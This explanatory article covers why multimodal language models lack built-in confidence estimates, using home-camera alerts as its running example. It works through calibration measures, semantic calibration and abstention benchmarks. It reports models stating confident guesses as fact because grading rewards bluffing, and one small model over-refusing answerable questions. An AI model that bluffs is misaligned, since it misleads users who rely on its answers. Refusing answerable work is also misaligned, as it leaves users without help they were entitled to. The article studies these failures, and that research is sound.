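# Why multimodal language models lack built-in confidence estimates, and why context-dependent judgements expose the gap

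## What is a confidence estimate, and what makes one good?

A multimodal language model takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in text. A confidence estimate is a number that gives the probability that one of the model's answers is right. Researchers call the production of such numbers uncertainty quantification, and they usually give the probability that the answer is wrong instead. Multimodal language models do not ordinarily output a confidence estimate, so people who want one have to get it by other means.

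Suppose a home security camera records an adult opening the back door of a house at 2 a.m. The camera company's software passes the clip to a model and asks whether anything abnormal is happening, and the model answers "normal". That may well be correct, since people let their dogs out at night, but the adult may also be a burglar who found the door unlocked. The answer doesn't show whether the evidence for it was strong or weak, and the sleeping owner gets no alert either way.

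Many homes already have cameras that send AI-written alerts. Wyze, a camera maker with more than 13 million users by its own count, has offered them since early 2025. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes unhedged alerts that some camera owners have received, including one that the neighbour's house was burning, when it was a car's brake lights, and another that a bear was walking past, when it was a raccoon. Those mistakes caused a fright, but others could do more harm. In May 2026 Google began letting early-access users start any household routine from an event that its Gemini model recognises on camera, according to Android Authority's *Google Home is supercharging what your smart cameras can do* (2026), so a wrong answer can now switch on the floodlights before anybody has read it.

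*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same bare format in its simplest set-up, which prompted models to answer 0 for no anomaly or 1 for an anomaly. The benchmark contains 1,203 home-camera clips. When human annotators could not agree on a clip because it showed too little context, they labelled it "vague abnormal". The team scored these clips as abnormal, so a model could not get credit for recognising the ambiguity.

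### From pixels to a probability for each word

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the typical model into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then mixes information between the vectors, so the vector for a square showing part of a door also carries information about the hand on the handle. A small connecting network converts these vectors to the format that the language model uses for tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. The picture and question then form one sequence. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) points out that only the input stage differs from a text-only model. The training objective and the output stay the same.

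The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a working system built this way. For video, the system places a timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames, as ordinary text. The timestamp gives a position in the video. The time of night is a large part of the evidence in the back-door clip, but the model receives it only if the camera prints it on the picture or the software writes it into the prompt.

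Some newer models drop the encoder and feed the image squares to the language model almost raw. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) predict that this design will catch up with the standard one within practical training budgets. Dropping the encoder makes no difference here, because the language model still produces its answer one token at a time.

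To produce a token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 100,000 of them. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

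Changing the temperature can greatly change a token's probability, even when the clip and the model's scores stay the same. Suppose that after the back-door clip only two tokens have scores high enough to matter, 2 for "normal" and 1 for "abnormal". At a temperature of 1, which reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training, "normal" gets 73%. At a temperature of 2 it gets 62%, and at 0.1 it gets 99.995%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the top token, and as it grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely.

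The probability a model computes is the probability that a certain token comes next, and an operator can move it from 62% to 99.995% by changing the temperature setting. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating uncertainty on twelve models. They found that the spread of the token probabilities was a much weaker indicator of errors at a temperature of 0.1, a common choice for generating answers, than at 1.0.

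Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which many papers treat as interchangeable. Confidence applies to a single answer, while uncertainty applies to the whole spread of answers the model could have given. The distinction hardly matters when the only choices are "normal" and "abnormal". It matters more with free-text descriptions, because a model may spread its probability over dozens of possible sentences and still give one of them far more than any other.

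### Two ways to be unsure about the back door

If the clip shows the adult only from behind, and nothing else in the input indicates who lives in the house, no amount of training will enable the model to determine whether the adult is a resident. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the input itself, so a better model given the same input could not remove it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term with the standard example of a fair coin toss. Liu and colleagues give an example closer to the clip, the question "What is the capital of this country?" Even a perfect model could not answer it, because the question does not name the country.

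In that case, naming the country is enough to resolve the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed input. Adding a list of residents or a second camera at the gate might remove it entirely.

Now suppose instead that the adult is carrying a crowbar. The crowbar is plainly visible in the grey infrared picture, but the model had little infrared footage in its training data and cannot tell it from an umbrella. This is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more training or a better model could remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate it with the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. The digit is always 5, but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave it as 6.

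One clip can easily involve both ambiguous input and missing knowledge, and a single confidence of 60% does not show how much each contributes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the standard measures of confidence treat the two alike, even though they call for different responses. Ambiguous input is a reason to abstain, while missing knowledge is a reason to look something up or train further. The uncertainty about the back-door clip comes mostly from ambiguity, because the clip is a contextual anomaly, an observation that is abnormal under one set of conditions and normal under another.

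### One hundred clips

A good confidence estimate should be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It should also have good ranking quality, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. An estimate can easily have either property without the other.

For example, two models might both label all 100 night-time clips in a set "normal" when 90 of them are, so each model is right 90 times. One, the constant model, gives 90% confidence to every answer. The other, the sorting model, gives 70% to each of its 90 right answers and 60% to each of its 10 wrong ones.

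The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help find the ten bad clips. The sorting model finds all ten, though its confidence estimates are badly calibrated because the answers it marks 70% are always right and the answers it marks 60% are always wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a figure on the second problem. The evaluator groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

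ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The constant model has one bin and no gap, so its ECE is 0. The sorting model has a gap of 0.3 on 90% of its answers and 0.6 on the other 10%, so its ECE is 0.33. That figure depends on the bins. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the sorting model's average confidence is 69% against an accuracy of 90%, and its ECE drops to 0.21 although no answer has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticise the measure for this sensitivity. They also observe that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer, as the constant model does.

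The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Here the constant model scores 0.09 and the sorting model scores 0.117, even though the sorting model is the one that can spot its errors. The penalty for being underconfident on 90 right answers outweighs the benefit of the sorting.

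AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence, and so lower uncertainty, than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Ties count as half a win (*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, 2026), so the constant model gets 0.5. The sorting model gets 1, and would still get 1 if its two confidences were 2% and 1%.

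| Measure | Constant model | Sorting model | Sorting model, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.117 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that only one of the two defects can be fixed by changing the reported numbers. Anyone with enough labelled clips can discover that the sorting model is always right when it reports 70% and always wrong when it reports 60%, and can replace those numbers with 100% and 0%. This is called recalibration. It can't improve the constant model, because every clip has the same number and would still share one after the change, and 90% is already the best single number to use.

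All three measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Most benchmarks can provide both, though free-text descriptions are harder to score because many different ones may be acceptable. But developers seldom report these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

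### Thresholds need ranking, costs need calibration

The simplest use of a confidence estimate is selective prediction, in which the system answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for example by replying "I don't know", or defers by passing the clip to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of clips it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers.

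With the sorting model, a cut-off anywhere between 60% and 70% confidence gives 90% coverage and zero risk. With the constant model, a cut-off can only accept all 100 clips, at 10% risk, or none. Answering a random half would not help, because about a tenth of those answers would still be wrong. These results depend only on the order of the confidence estimates, not on what the numbers mean.

Seifi and colleagues calculate the maximum coverage possible with perfect ranking. If a model's accuracy is a and the operator will tolerate a risk of r, this maximum is a/(1 − r), which includes every right answer plus as many wrong ones as the tolerance allows. For 90% accuracy and a 5% tolerance it is 0.947, so out of 100 clips the model could answer 94, four of them wrongly. Real estimators fall well short. On short answers, where the study's twelve models averaged 62% accuracy, the maximum at 20%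 risk was 0.78 and the best method reached 0.51. The gap came from wrong answers with high confidence estimates, and recalibration did not close it.

Calibration is necessary when someone has to weigh one kind of error against another. Suppose a needless alert counts as a loss of 1 and a missed intruder as a loss of 5, and the software sends an alert whenever staying silent has the higher expected loss. With the constant model, the expected loss per clip is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for silence and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for an alert. The software therefore stays silent throughout and misses ten intruders, for a total loss of 50. If it takes the sorting model's scores at face value, the expected loss on a "70%" clip appears to be 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for silence and 0.7 for an alert. It therefore sends alerts on all 100 clips, 90 of them needless, for a total loss of 90. The sorting model produces the worse result even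 though it ranks the clips perfectly. After relabelling, the software sends alerts only on the ten clips with intruders, and the total loss is zero.

Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration in deployment. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) gives ranking a weight of 0.6 and calibration 0.4 when choosing between versions of a confidence estimator for vision-language models, on the grounds that ranking is the main practical requirement but a grossly miscalibrated score cannot serve as a probability. Seifi and colleagues put more emphasis on ranking, calling its improvement the means to safe deployment. The example of the 100 clips supports prioritising ranking, since relabelling the scores can correct their calibration but cannot create an order that was never there. However, relabelling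 requires labelled clips, and a newly installed kitchen camera has none.

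## Why does training leave a model without a confidence in its answer?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who work on home-camera alerts at the University of Washington and Wyze, wrote in *ALARM* (2025) that multimodal language models "lack an intrinsic capacity for uncertainty quantification". They were worried about events that are anomalous in one household and routine in another.

Saying that a model lacks a confidence estimate could mean that no part of the model is built to output one, that nothing the model computes helps tell right answers from wrong ones, or that the model computes such information but the user never sees it.

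Language models lack a built-in confidence estimate in the sense that they are designed to output only probabilities for the next token. Usable information about confidence still exists in at least one large class of models, the base models, which have had only next-token training. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often damages this information, and a user who receives only a sentence of text can't see what is left of it.

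### One meaning, many strings

Even someone who can see every token probability has to decide which to treat as the model's confidence in its answer. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These answers mean the same thing, but each string has its own probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the first token is "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's" with 0.30, "The" with 0.20 and "Rome" with 0.10. Suppose also that "The" always continues "capital of France is", and that "It's" and "The capital of France is" are each followed by "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Rome" with 0.1.

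| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 |
| It's Paris | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Rome, in any phrasing | 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.15 |

If the model answers with the full sentence "The capital of France is Paris", three probabilities could serve as its confidence. The whole sentence has a probability of 18%. The word "Paris" has a probability of 90%, but only after the model has written "The capital of France is". The probability that the model answers Paris in any wording is 85%, which is the number a user would want.

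The split can also change which answer is most probable. Say the question about the back-door clip is "Who is this?", and the model gives 30% to "A burglar", 10% to "An intruder", 25% to "A resident", 20% to "Someone who lives there" and 15% to "The homeowner". The most probable string is "A burglar", but 60% of the probability is on answers that mean the person lives there. With the temperature close to zero, the software would pick "A" as the first token and "burglar" as the second, and the owner would get a burglar alert.

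The probability of a whole answer is a worse measure of confidence when the answer is long. A 20-token description has a probability of only 36% even if each token has a probability of 95%.

These problems do not arise when the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test or the 0 or 1 in the simplest set-up of SmartHome-Bench, because the token's probability is then the answer's probability. That probability may still be badly calibrated.

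### Adding up the strings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) worked out what it would take for a model to be calibrated over meanings. They start from a "collapsing function", B, which is any rule that takes a question and a response and assigns the response to one of a fixed set of classes. A rule that sorts responses by meaning would put all three Paris strings in one class.

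Applying the rule to everything the model might write turns the language model into a classifier. The probability of class k for question x is the total probability of all the strings z that the rule puts in that class:

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k

The model's answer is then the class with the largest total, and its semantic confidence is that total. It is 85% for the capital of France and 60% for the person at the back door. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence is calibrated. (Semantic entropy, a better-known relative, measures the spread over all the classes instead of the share of the largest.)

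Nobody can list every string a model might write, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the totals by drawing 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and counting how many fell in each class. For trivia questions, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and judged which answers were equivalent, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one. For most of the maths questions, they only needed to compare the final numbers.

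A model may be calibrated under one rule for grouping answers and not under another. For the back-door clip, "a resident" and "a house guest" are separate answers if the rule sorts by identity, but both count as "normal" if it sorts by verdict.

### Why next-token training should calibrate meanings

Next-token training does not score meanings, so it is surprising that it calibrates the probabilities a model gives them. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the cross-entropy loss, which the training minimises. For each piece of training text, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text.

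Take all the questions on which a model has 70% semantic confidence, and suppose it is right on only 60% of them. There is an easy way to lower its loss. Multiply the probability of every string in the top class by 6/7, which brings the class down to 60%, and multiply everything else by 4/3, which brings the rest up to 40%. The average loss per question changes by

−(0.6 × ln(6/7) + 0.4 × ln(4/3)) ≈ −0.023

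The improvement is small but achievable, and its size does not depend on how many phrasings the class contains. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

The proof doesn't show that real models reach that state. The claim that they do relies on an assumption from earlier work on neural networks, that a base model will already have made any improvement that was easy to learn. This assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible. A theorem about slightly larger networks partly supports it.

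For the adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict its own distribution over answers before it begins to write. It writes one token at a time, so it can't directly lower the probability of every answer that means Paris. It has to adjust the probability of "It's" before any city has appeared, and the right adjustment depends on how likely "It's" is to lead to Paris. The model doesn't have to know which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such predictions at each point in the text, a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment. This shows that the adjustment is simple to represent, but not that training would find it.

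Only one step of the argument has been fully proved, so the argument as a whole is a conjecture. If it is right, base models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly. There is no reason to expect the same after reinforcement learning, which minimises a different quantity, or when a model reasons at length first, because it usually can't predict the outcome of a long calculation before doing it.

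### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. They asked for answers in a word or phrase and in a full sentence, and for the maths problems they also asked for answers after step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

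Nearly all the base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, and neither size nor accuracy made much difference. Models with a billion parameters or fewer got far more of these questions wrong than large ones did, but their semantic confidence was correspondingly lower.

With chain of thought, base models became underconfident on the maths problems. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a weak lead over the others. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning end in the same number and that number is right nearly every time, the semantic confidence is 60% and the accuracy is close to 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the competition problems, so no single correction would fix both.

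The team also tested the proposed cause by adding a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and training them to output, straight from the question, the same mixture of final answers that the model produced by its usual route. The model tended to be well calibrated when the extra weights could match this mixture closely. They couldn't in the chain-of-thought cases or when the smallest model answered in sentences, and in those cases the model wasn't well calibrated. Because this check doesn't use the correct answers, it could in principle flag an unreliable set-up on unlabelled questions.

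Image classifiers, by contrast, are sometimes severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when people stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to get worse.

All four question sets are text, so these results don't directly cover the back-door clip. The argument is about questions represented as strings of tokens, so it should extend to a base model that takes images, but only for images like those in its training data. The team expects calibration to fail on unfamiliar material and on questions that invite common misconceptions. The clip's infrared footage of a back garden may well be unfamiliar.

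Calibration is a property of a model over a whole set of questions, so a model could be calibrated across thousands of households and still be badly wrong about the one where a nurse comes home from the late shift at 2 a.m.

The wording of the question also causes trouble, because the collapsing function merges different phrasings of the answer but not of the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can give quite different distributions of answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The spread of answers to one prompt may then reflect its wording as much as what the model knows. Spreading the samples over several paraphrases gave better uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy. The paper calls this an improvement in calibration, but it used AUROC,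 which measures ranking rather than calibration.

### What post-training does to the signal

For alerts, hardly anyone uses models that answer directly and have had no post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the post-trained versions they tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The clearest comparison is between three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was the base model. The second had also had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and the loss is still cross-entropy. The third had then gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer, and it was significantly miscalibrated. The other two were better calibrated. Turning a model into an assistant therefore does not seem to cause miscalibration by itself, but changing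 the objective does.

A small calculation shows why changing the objective could have this effect. Suppose a model answers "normal" 70% of the time and "abnormal" 30% of the time on clips of one kind, and 70% of these clips are normal. Cross-entropy training would not change these proportions, because they already match the data. Now suppose the developer instead rewards the model with 1 point for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Answering in the same proportions earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while answering "normal" every time earns 0.70. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards answering "normal" on every clip. If the model ends up doing so, 50 repeated samples will all agree, giving a semantic confidence of 100%, even though the answer is wrong on 30% of the clips.

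Real post-training uses more complicated rewards, and its effect isn't always this extreme. The theory allows a post-trained model to stay calibrated, but no longer gives a reason to expect it.

Researchers at Anthropic in 2022 and at OpenAI in 2023 found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could harm calibration on multiple-choice questions. The most often cited evidence is a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which shows a well-calibrated model before reinforcement learning and a much worse-calibrated one after it. Those models are long out of date, and multiple choice is the easy case because one token is the whole answer. The newer experiments matter more because they cover open-ended answers and separate the effects of different kinds of post-training, though they used open models rather than the leading commercial ones.

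### Grading that pays for guesses

Post-training could, in principle, teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever its answers are scattered. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why post-training often fails to do this. In the paper, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The prompt asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in the autumn. Seen together, the conflicting answers are obviously unreliable, but each one alone looks like a fact.

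A perfectly calibrated base model would behave in much the same way. If it has no information about a birthday, it should spread its probability over the whole year, and every time it writes a date it will pick one at random. Kalai and Vempala had argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that good text prediction leads to false statements even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper generalises the result by comparing writing with judging. Any language model can serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. For a base model trained on error-free text, the authors prove that

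error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the date never appeared in the training data, the model can judge whether an answer is valid little better than chance, and the lower bound on the error rate for generated answers is close to 100% unless δ is large. The same analysis gives a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

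A model that stops making such errors must therefore depart from calibration in this sense. But δ only compares how often the model writes various kinds of text with how often they occur in the training data. A model could answer "I don't know" far more often than its training data did and still have a perfectly calibrated estimate of whether its best guess is right.

According to Kalai and colleagues, the way people grade post-trained models keeps them from admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score even for an unknown birthday, where p is 1/365.

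Exams for people sometimes deal with this by subtracting points for mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the examiner picks. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For two answers to questions about home-camera clips, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 95%, the expected scores are these:

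| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer when more confident than | Score at 60% | Score at 95% | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined use the grading in the first row. The exception, WildBench, can give some credit for admitting ignorance, but under its rubric such an admission may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. SmartHome-Bench has the same flaw, because its scoring gave no credit for recognising that a clip was ambiguous.

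"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one. It recommends doing this in widely used benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would do little if those benchmarks continued to reward bluffing.

### How well the grading account holds up

The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added experiments comparing two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions chosen to be hard. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model had higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 per mistake it would score about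 −56 per 100 questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt specified no penalty for mistakes, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower under ordinary grading because it declined more often, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

The team also tested four leading models as of February 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). All four declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better to answer "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above the stated confidence level would not be expected to score below zero. This is good evidence that leading assistants were still overconfident well after the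 GPT-4 chart, at least on hard questions.

Grading can discourage an improvement. In one simple safeguard, the model answered twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking at the usual leaderboard would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

These experiments show that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing the benchmarks cause. Neither version of the paper compares the same model trained under two grading rules, so the claim that leaderboards lead models to guess rests on an argument about developers' incentives. That argument is plausible, since developers do choose between models by their scores. The mathematical part of the paper has more direct support. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns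 that largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and false statements.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument that under right-or-wrong grading the best strategy is never to abstain, but adds that human feedback can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct, and that fine-tuning often sharpens the token probabilities. If so, new scoring rules for benchmarks would remove only part of the overconfidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) likewise points to human raters, who tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

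The same paper raises a more radical objection, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. On that view, nobody can eliminate false answers, so the realistic aim is to manage and disclose them. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the truth, including "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count only false answers. A system made of a small database and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates by Kalai and colleagues' definition, but it isn't much use.

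Kalai and colleagues define an error using only the prompt and the response, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. It is the most important one for contextual anomalies. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles, the theory cannot count the answer as an error, because neither text shows that the person meant landlines. The back-door clip has the same problem, because the input doesn't show who lives in the house. Better grading would reward a model for declining such questions, but whoever writes the benchmark would first have to label them as unanswerable from the input.

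### Who gets to see the probabilities

The amount of remaining signal a user can recover depends on who runs the model. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model can read the score of every vocabulary entry at every step. Nakkiran and colleagues obtained all their models this way. A company that rents a model over the internet sees only what the provider chooses to return. If the provider returns only text, the company cannot check whether "normal" had a probability of 51% or 99%.

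Access to token probabilities matters less than it may seem, however. For answers longer than one token, the probabilities must still be added up across wordings with the same meaning. This is usually done by asking the same question many times and counting how often each meaning appears, which requires only the text. Cox and colleagues designed their paraphrasing method for models whose probabilities they could not see, and the *Nature* experiments checked consistency using only the models' written answers. The camera company could do the same with the back-door clip, though it would have to run the model several times for each alert. But if post-training has pushed the model to answer "normal" for every such clip, the repeated answers will all agree and give no sign of the burglar.

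## Do models notice when an image or video does not settle the question?

Some multimodal language models often decline to answer when a photo is too blurred to read, but usually answer when a clear picture lacks the information needed to answer the question. The back-door clip, for example, may clearly show the adult, the door and the garden but not who lives in the house.

### What a picture adds to the problem

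The image encoder turns every square of the picture into a vector of the same length, whether the square shows a well-lit hand or sensor noise, and attaches no estimate of uncertainty. The vectors may still contain some information about blur or darkness, but nothing in the design makes the language model use it.

A picture also adds sources of doubt. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes doubt about the image, doubt about the text and doubt about the match between them. For the back-door clip, the doubt is about the image if rain on the lens hides the adult's face, and about the text if the software's question is vague, such as "Is this all right?" The doubt is about the match if the clip is sharp and the question is sensible, such as "Does this person live here?", but the clip doesn't show the answer.

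A language model can fill in missing evidence with expectations it learned from text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that gradually blurred the images in twelve question-answering benchmarks. A large share of three models' answers stayed the same under severe or even total blurring. The models' later layers gave more weight to expectations from text than to visual information, and this scored well on the benchmarks. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of accounts of people opening their own back doors might answer "normal" while barely using the clip.

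Models also rarely predict when a missing input would change their answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) withheld the image or the text and then restored it. Restoring it changed the answer on a median of up to 70% of a task's inputs. The models called the evidence insufficient far too rarely, although they were often right when they did.

### Pairs of videos with one change

To test whether a model recognises missing evidence, researchers need cases where the evidence is certainly missing. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), developed at Meta, provides 1,404 such cases made with a physics simulator. Each has an answerable version, called the control, and a version called the void, where a single change makes the answer impossible to determine.

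In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome in the void video. In another 500, the void video stops early, for instance while a die is still tumbling, and the motion is too sensitive to its starting conditions for anyone to work out the result from the frames. The other 702 pairs keep the control video and change the question, for example to "What is the weight of the red color?"

Sixteen models answered under three prompts. The standard prompt does not mention abstaining. The guided prompt adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" when there is not enough evidence. The third prompt requires a reason and a final answer in JSON, a structured format. A panel of three models, one of them also among the sixteen, then read each response and voted on whether it was an abstention. A response that admitted doubt but still picked an option, such as "left", counted as an answer.

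A model could catch every void by never answering anything. To prevent this from earning a good score, the team devised the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention rate on voids − abstention rate on controls)

Accuracy is the share of control questions the model gets right. A model that always abstains has an accuracy of 0, and one that never abstains has a difference of 0, so both score 0. Despite its name, PECS does not measure calibration, because it doesn't use stated probabilities.

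With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 53.3% of the control questions right in the set of videos that stop early. It abstained on 42.7% of the voids and 1.0% of the controls, so its score for this set was

0.533 × (0.427 − 0.010) = 0.222

It scored 0.306 on the scenes with walls, and 0.293 and 0.347 on the two sets of altered questions. Its four scores average 0.292, the best result for any model with the standard prompt.

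| Model | Abstention on voids, standard | PECS, standard | Abstention on voids, guided | Abstention on controls, guided | PECS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 0.292 | 78% | 4% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 0.197 | 86% | 5% | 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 0.126 | 64% | 2% | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 0.018 | 34% | 1% | 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 0.160 | 76% | 26% | 0.215 |

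The guided prompt raised the best PECS to 0.568, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached with a low reasoning budget. Its accuracy was 0.71, which would also have been its PECS if it had told voids from controls perfectly. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 therefore came from wrong answers to control questions. With the standard prompt, the same model had almost the same accuracy but scored only 0.197, mainly because it answered most of the voids.

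One added instruction made this difference without teaching the model any physics, so the model must already have been able to tell that evidence was missing in many of the cases it failed earlier. The instruction worked less well for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model, which then refused to answer a quarter of the questions it could have answered. The JSON prompt had no consistent effect.

### Strange questions are easier to catch

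Models abstained much more often when the question made no sense than when the video stopped early. In the scenes with unpredictable motion, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 55% of the nonsensical questions but only 7% of the videos that stopped early. With the wall scenes included, the median ratio of the first rate to the second across the sixteen models was about 4.

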